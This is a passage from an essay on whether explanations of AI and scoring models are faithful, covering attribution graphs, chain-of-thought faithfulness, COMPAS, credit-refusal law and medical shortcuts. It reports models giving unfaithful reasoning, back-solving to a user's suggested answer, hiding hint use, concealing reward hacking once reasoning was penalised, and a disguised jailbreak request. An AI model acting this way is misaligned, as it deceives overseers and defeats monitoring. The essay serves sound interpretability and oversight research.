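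Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head (a component that selects which earlier text to draw on) at a time. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had never seen. The worst case was a head that seemed to help copy words from earlier in the function. With that head simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the new languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

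These were small networks, so the percentages don't carry over to current language models. But simplified networks, like surrogate models, can closely match the original on familiar data and still differ from it elsewhere. Randomised-weight tests would not have caught this problem, because the simplified networks did depend on what the originals had learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

To interpret a large language model, researchers first have to decide which parts to study. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. One likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

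A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second, simpler network that describes the activity of one layer, which is a long list of numbers x, as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a<sub>N</sub>d<sub>N</sub>

Each d<sub>i</sub> is a fixed pattern of activity, and a<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call these patterns features, although they are different from the input features in earlier sections. There can be millions of them, but only a few should be active at once. Training therefore minimises

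squared error of the reconstruction + λ × penalty for active features

As with the rule lists, a larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate description. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading text in which it is strongly active, then give it a label such as "Texas".

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related method, the cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity, while a transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from that part's input, so it can replace that part. In the results below for the largest transcoders, a token is a word or part of a word, and an error of 0% would be a perfect reconstruction.

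| Model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Even an error of 11.5% matters, because errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers substituted the transcoder for the corresponding parts of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Still, because the two models often give different results, a description of the substitute can't fully describe the original.

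The missing part, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter", can include what a safety researcher wants to know. In one example, someone used scrambled capital letters to disguise a request for password-stealing software, and Claude refused it. Almost everything the researchers could trace back to the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so they couldn't tell how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because it is rare in training data.

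Labels add a further simplification. Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Even so, the researchers mislabelled many features when they looked only at examples of text. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Claude completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve.

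### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues connect them in an attribution graph, which describes the computation for one prompt:

1. Substitute the transcoder for the parts of the network it imitates. The result is called the replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original at each point. Fix the attention patterns, which determine where each token draws information from, at their original values.
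3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and connect them with arrows that show how much each node adds to the next.
4. Remove the nodes that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar meanings by hand and label the groups.
6. Strengthen or suppress those features in the original network, and check that the effects match the graph.

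After the second step, the model's output exactly matches the original's, whatever the features mean. Matching outputs are therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and that evidence has to come from the last step.

Each arrow is a fixed amount, and a feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that lead to it, so every step of the graph has the same additive form as a LIME or SHAP explanation. The graph can still represent an interaction, because a feature becomes active only when its total input is high enough. For example, the second part of Network 1 in the drug example stays at zero until the two doses add up to more than 1.

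The fourth step makes the graph smaller but less complete. Completeness is roughly the share of influence in the graph that comes from the remaining features and tokens rather than from error terms or deleted nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report the following scores for a prompt in which the model finishes an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
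| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams printed in the papers are simpler still, because they group nodes and often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". Most people read this version, but it has no completeness score because Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour it explains.

### What the graphs have explained

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To test these paths, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that its answer depends on an intermediate step for the state. The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the explanation that the model works out the state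 first is true but incomplete.

Such results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is the researchers' own judgement, and it doesn't measure how often a graph was convincing but wrong.

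Ameisen and colleagues partly tested how well their graphs match the original network. They switched off features in that network and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but far from perfect guide to which connections matter. They also made the same change in the error-corrected replacement and in the original, and found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different in subsequent layers. A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

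Holding the attention patterns fixed causes other failures. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct. That depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The graph is accurate about what it covers, but it omits the step most people would want explained.

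The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. When the model makes up a fact about someone, an important part of the explanation may be that these features stayed inactive, which a graph of active features would not show.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Reasoning in plain language is much easier to read than a graph, but it can describe a different calculation from the one the network carried out. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36 + 59 and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph showed two parallel paths instead. One gave a rough sum near 92, the other gave the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95.

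The answer was correct and the explanation described a valid method, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The model's explanations of addition imitate those in its training text, but it learned to add in a different way. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to be faithful, because the network takes its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. Lindsey and colleagues found both faithful and unfaithful examples. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as the written steps implied. But it couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423, and sometimes wrote that it had used a calculator when it didn't have one.

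In another version, the user said the final answer should be 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, the model had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, its written reasoning consistently led to the new one.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

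Anthropic tested this kind of omission on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata or leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

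*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), however, finds that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning, mention such cues significantly more often than other models, and suggests that training with rule-based rewards encourages this.

How often models acknowledge using a hint varies widely with the model and the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports average rates across five types of hint, from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. On average, models acknowledged leaked grading code 73.8% of the time, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 34.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged grading code 96.4% of the time and a user's suggestion only 24.2% of the time. A single faithfulness score would hide this difference, and testing only grading code would lead someone to trust the model far too much.

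In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 averages 66.6%, well above the 39% Anthropic reported. The two studies use somewhat different questions and hints, but part of the gap may come from the judge, another language model that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Different judges can classify the same text quite differently. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often reasoning is faithful in general.

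Hint tests have two other weaknesses. If the hint is correct, the model may have found the right answer by itself on the second attempt, in which case not mentioning the hint isn't a failure. The questions are also short enough that a model can often answer them without writing out any reasoning. On a task that takes many written steps, the model may depend on those steps much more, which would make it harder to leave out an important influence.

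### A penalty that changed the explanation

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results without solving the problem.

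*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in its reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the figures would be:

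| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

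The same run also shows how useful written reasoning can be when nobody trains it to look good. At the start, the model mentioned 89% of the shortcuts, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught most of them.

Other developments could make this harder. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and that the test didn't exist when Google released the model. A model with more control could more easily leave something out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carries a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. The more a model reasons this way, the less a reader can learn from its text. Several companies also show users only a summary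 of reasoning that may already be incomplete.

### What partial accounts are good for

Written reasoning is more useful for everyday monitoring. It is available for almost any prompt and anyone can read it, whereas an attribution graph takes an expert considerable time and often explains little. Internal methods give better evidence about a specific claim, because researchers can change the relevant part of the network and see what happens. They are most valuable when the written reasoning is suspect, as with the invented cosine.

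Lindsey and colleagues used them in this way on a model that other Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so its account of its motives was unreliable. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey's team found a feature for such flaws that was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the 100 texts when the conversation format was removed. In one example, suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

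That is useful evidence of a hidden influence, even though the graph left out much of the computation. The same features explained less in another case, where the model recommended putting chocolate in soup. Most of the influence on that recommendation came through other paths, which seemed to have formed during training specifically for recipes. The researchers also knew which goal to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have a harder task.

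A partial account can also suggest a test nobody would otherwise have tried. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem. A doctor could compare that intermediate diagnosis with her own, which she can't do with a list of influential words. But this was a textbook case, and in a more ambiguous one the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two diagnoses.

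In May 2025, Anthropic released software that produces these graphs for models whose parameters are public. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. Outside researchers can now check such claims on models that Anthropic didn't choose.

Some researchers have given up full understanding as their immediate goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple linear classifier trained on the same internal activity, and it reduced its work on them. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it would focus on specific safety problems and judge methods by measurable progress on them, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. A linear classifier doesn't explain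 how a network uses the information it detects, but its errors are much easier to measure than those in a diagram of the network's reasoning, because a developer can count the harmful requests it misses.

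## Where has a simplified account passed for transparency?

Most people affected by a model see a formula in a manual, a short list of reasons or a coloured patch on an X-ray, and never see the model's parameters. These accounts can mislead people about the model, for example by suggesting that it uses a feature it ignores. They can also mislead people about the world, when someone reads a correct description of the model as a fact about crime, credit or disease. Comparing an account with the model exposes only errors about the model.

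### COMPAS and race

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS (it now trades as equivant), printed an equation for its violence score in a guide for practitioners. With numbered weights, it is

violence score = −w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · education and work + w₅ · history of noncompliance

The guide left out the weights and didn't explain how questionnaire answers produced the last three terms. The equation has no term for race.

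In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS for racial disparities without knowing the full calculation behind its scores. As one of its two main kinds of evidence, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
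| Scored low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

These figures don't depend on any assumption about how COMPAS works.

The other evidence is a logistic regression that predicts whether a defendant got a medium or high score. Its features include race, age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending. Being black adds 0.477 to the log odds, which ProPublica reported as a 45% higher chance of a higher score. That figure is correct for a man aged 25 to 45 who had no prior offences, was charged with a felony and was not arrested again. His predicted probability is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With five prior offences, the probabilities would be 45% and 57%, a relative increase of only 26%.

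Critics took ProPublica's regression as a claim about how COMPAS works internally. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), ProPublica reasoned that COMPAS must depend on race because a model that imitated it depended on race. That inference fails because, as Rudin pointed out, an imitation can use race even if the original doesn't. In its account of its methods, ProPublica more cautiously presents the regression as a test for disparities after adjusting for other factors.

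Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. Their method relies on the guide's statement that only the two age terms lower the score. Someone with no criminal history before the current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, and the lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age alone. If the published equation were exact, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

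The scores fall with age along a bent line. The general reoffending score falls by about 0.056 points per year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score falls by 0.205 points per year up to about 22 and by only 0.025 after 48. The researchers couldn't check these estimates against the real formula, and the estimates depend on the data including someone with the lowest possible risk answers at most ages.

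Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age from the COMPAS general score and tested whether race helped predict the rest. Adding race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for boosted trees. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

However, a small fall in average error can come from a noticeable difference between groups. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's regression were black. For a group of that size, an average difference of roughly 0.2 points would produce the fall in the linear model's error. An age difference of almost four years changes the score of a defendant under 33 by the same amount. Such a difference between groups wouldn't show that COMPAS uses race, because the researchers had none of the answers to its 12 questions on work and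 education or its 10 on drug use, and those answers may differ between groups.

They also mistakenly criticize ProPublica's regression for assuming that the score changes linearly with age. ProPublica's published table divides age into three bands, though the bands have a similar weakness. On the reconstructed curve, the general score falls by about 0.74 points between ages 26 and 44, which are in the same band. If black defendants within a band were younger on average, the regression could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

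The regression therefore can't establish whether COMPAS relies on race. The scores may still treat the two groups differently, because their error rates still differ. Rudin and colleagues also reject that difference as evidence of bias, since a score based only on age shows a similar one. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply by criminologists, also concludes that ProPublica failed to show bias. These objections concern what should count as unfair, and a complete copy of the formula wouldn't settle them.

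### What the defendant could check

Northpointe replied that its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that technical details such as transformations of variables were beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker object that the guide prints an equation, which readers would naturally take as exact. The simplification clearly passed for disclosure, because anyone who read the guide could see that it left out the weights but not that it left out the bends in the age curve.

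Critics of COMPAS have also simplified it, often describing it as a model with 137 inputs, the number of items on its questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of these items measure a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137.

Northpointe also said that every agency using its scores has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Defendants don't have that access. After a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling, reports to sentencing judges in that state must include a warning that the company has kept its method secret. The warning is accurate, but a defendant can't use it to check a score.

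After a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, he discovered an error on his COMPAS form. He couldn't show that it had affected his score, so he couldn't get the decision changed. He knew the inputs but needed the rule that connected them to the score.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary,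 more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 45:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
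|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| Credit history | 15 | 20 | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |

The main reason is existing debt under the first comparison and income under the second. Both comparisons describe the model correctly, but they answer different questions, and the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant in the notice which comparison it used.

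Both methods assume that each factor has its own score. This is true of a GAM without pair terms, where comparing an applicant with all others gives the same ranking as interventional SHAP. In a model with interactions, no factor has a score of its own. The commentary allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity without separate scores to compare.

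An accurate list of reasons for refusal can also leave out what an applicant would have to change to be approved. Suppose one lender refuses people only if they have both a large debt and a short time in their job, while another refuses people with either problem. Both lenders could send an applicant with both problems the same notice, listing "existing debt" and "length of employment". Paying off the debt would be enough to get approved by the first lender but not by the second.

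### The regulator's position on complex models

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to black boxes. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In an unusually direct demand for faithfulness, a note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate models and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

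The CFPB (2024) addressed vague reasons in a later circular, released in September 2023 and then printed in the Federal Register. It said that if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, the lender would probably break the law by reporting "insufficient projected income". Ticking the closest reason on the regulator's sample form wasn't enough either. Doing so would mislead the applicant about the model, and they might spend months trying to raise an income that hadn't determined the result.

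Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the agency didn't dispute the documents' content.

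Lenders that use complex models must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars never created legal requirements. But lenders no longer have the federal agency's explicit statement that an unvalidated post-hoc explanation may not be good enough.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason for refusing credit could therefore be faithful to the model and still conceal unfair lending. The same month, the advocacy group Better Markets said that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignored the fair-lending risks that arise when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons,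 according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to disclose their use of AI, show rejected customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help someone in Rodríguez's position find an error, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the error changed the decision. A bank could easily check that by running the model again on the corrected data.

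### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this right requires.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that her score gave equal weight to certain sociodemographic data, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

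The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes such information from disclosure.

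The ruling requires an account that is both short and faithful. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a plausible story about how credit scores usually work. But the ruling doesn't set a test for faithfulness, and the suggested counterfactual has the weakness Günther and colleagues identified: a smaller change might also have been enough. The customer also wouldn't know whether the answer would be the same if she moved house. A company could reduce both problems by reporting the smallest sufficient change and saying what it held fixed.

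Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right often doesn't. However, an organisation could describe the system's role accurately ("the score was one of three things we considered") without revealing how the system produced the score.

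Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. The EU has moved to postpone the rules that define and regulate this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't change Article 86's date, but the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before the postponed rules begin.

### Shortcuts in medical images

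In the medical cases, unlike COMPAS, researchers had full access to the models. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, partly from metal markers that radiographers place beside the patient. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have seemed to predict pneumonia quite well. The networks usually did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

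DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so features of the source helped predict the diagnosis. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that distinguish the body's left side from its right, as well as parts of the lungs. Oh and Jin (2026) use the study in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* to show what a saliency map can and can't reveal.

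The maps correctly showed that the model relied on the markers. When the researchers swapped a marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

In this case, the researchers recognised the shortcut from the explanations because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine. But a map highlights a marker in the same way as a diseased lung, and does not show that the marker is irrelevant to the disease. Someone who looked only at maps that happened to highlight the lungs might have been reassured.

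Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations help people find a misleading signal they don't already suspect. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals with no obvious location, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on such a signal when it didn't. Even when an explanation correctly exposes a shortcut, it may not help the user, as with the clinicians who followed a biased model despite its heat maps.

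### From the model to the world

Scientists often train a model on data about the brain, the climate or the economy, and then explain the model in order to learn about its subject. Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. They write the steps as

f ← h ← g

where f is the phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it, and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Testing the model's reliability compares the outputs of h with the outcomes of f. Testing faithfulness compares g with h. Neither test examines whether h produces its outputs in the way the phenomenon does.

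The COVID-19 networks are the easiest case, because testing at other hospitals exposed the problem. Oh and Jin next consider a misleading feature that predicts the disease everywhere anyone can test. Suppose that radiographers in every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that detects the position would make the same predictions as a model that detects the disease, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help researchers tell them apart. They would need a sick patient in the position usual for healthy ones, and they would have to know enough about the disease to see why that patient mattered.

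A faithful explanation would at least show that one model used the patient's position, but not that position was irrelevant to the disease, which is a medical question.

In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. One model of the two-drug table might calculate A + B − 2AB, while another checks each drug in turn. Both predict every patient correctly, but faithful explanations of them would describe different calculations. A pharmacologist could not learn from either explanation why the drugs cancel each other out in the body.

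This argument is convincing about mechanisms but less so about cause and effect in general, which Oh and Jin also include in a phenomenon's structure. If researchers had assigned the drugs at random, a doctor could use a model that matched every result to predict what happens when a patient stops taking one drug, whatever calculation the model used. But the doctor would need to know that the assignment was random, and Oh and Jin argue that such knowledge has to come from outside the model and its explanation.

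They give the same answer to the suggestion that scientists could build known causes into the model. A faithful explanation would then describe real causes, but only because the scientists had built them in. Oh and Jin do accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing, provided other theory or evidence makes those hypotheses plausible.

### The asthma pattern

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A separate program that learned readable rules from the same data found the pattern Lipton described, in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors attributed this to the fact that hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

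The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned similar patterns that the rules hadn't revealed.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with a GAM that included some pairwise terms and was about as accurate as the best black boxes. It also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but this time anyone could see the effect in the model, along with similar effects for other long-term illnesses such as chronic lung disease. Doctors could compare each curve with what they knew.

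Sending patients with asthma home because of the prediction would have been a mistake about the world rather than the model. More test cases from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because patients with asthma would have received the same care.

A readable model made the problem easier to find and to correct. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can remove the asthma term or redraw it, and know exactly how every prediction will change. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because the model could recover part of the same pattern from related features, such as other lung conditions.

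The correction still depends on the doctors' judgement. Setting the asthma term to zero gives these patients the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, but their true risk at home is probably higher. The data can't show how much higher, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without the extra care.

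## Can a simplification be incomplete without misleading?

An account can leave things out, and even include statements known to be false, and still be the best one for a particular purpose. Some philosophers of science hold this view of physics and biology, and a few have used it to defend methods like LIME.

### False models that give understanding

The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false of real molecules, so the law is not strictly true of any gas. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

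Physicists have more accurate equations. The van der Waals equation allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the two equations give these pressures in atmospheres:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 | 39.5 |

At ordinary pressure the difference is 0.4%, which rarely matters. In the smaller volume the ideal gas law's prediction is about 25% too high, but people who use the law know that it fails at high pressure.

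In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that the falsehoods in a model do more than save effort. She calls them felicitous when they reveal a pattern that a more accurate description would hide. For example, the Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, without describing how either species breeds. Detailed accounts of cheetahs and gazelles, or of starfish and molluscs, would be more accurate but would obscure the pattern these pairs share.

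Physicists could in principle replace the ideal gas law with the virial equation, adding terms until it is as precise as they like, and tell students to ignore most of the terms. Elgin replies that the extra terms would mislead students, because people assume that whatever they are told is relevant.

Her view allows an idealisation only if it doesn't distort anything that makes a difference to the question. A model that treats car buyers as perfectly rational may predict total sales well, because individual quirks cancel out, but it is useless to a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars. Users also have to know how to read the model. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle, and a pupil who doesn't know that the shape is exaggerated will learn something false.

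### Fleisher's defence of LIME

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies this view to post-hoc explanations in response to critics who call them rationalisations that produce only "ersatz understanding". A surrogate such as LIME's linear model calculates its output differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the critics conclude from this that the surrogate probably provides no significant understanding.

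Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gives some wrong answers, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before.

He finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. It gives unimportant features zero weight, much as the ideal gas law ignores attraction between molecules. It also leaves out some real influences so that the reader can concentrate on others. Biologists do the same when they explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes it easier to see how sharing benefits each bat in the long run. LIME ignores features that would matter only if they changed a lot, because an applicant is more likely to make small changes.

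The comparison is weakest for the zeros. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so when a model sets the attraction to zero, they recognise this as a simplification. A zero from LIME looks like a finding. The reader can't tell whether the black box ignores the feature, uses it in ways that cancel out, or uses it slightly less than the K features LIME reports. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives both drugs in the two-drug table a weight of zero, although the output depends entirely on them.

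Fleisher claims only that these methods can in principle provide understanding. He concedes that they often give conflicting explanations and that people can manipulate them, so successful uses may be rare at present. He would judge them by the standards for scientific models, such as accurate predictions. That is reasonable but hard to apply, because physicists could test one gas law for many years, whereas LIME fits a new model for every case.

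### When readers can't see the distortion

Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where the idealisations are. Many people who receive explanations from LIME or SHAP know little about machine learning, and readers are often overconfident about what they can learn from an explanation.

Her example of a harmful idealisation is a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To reduce computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from roads to farms, and they later removed the assumption. The same assumption might have done little harm in a study of air quality beside motorways.

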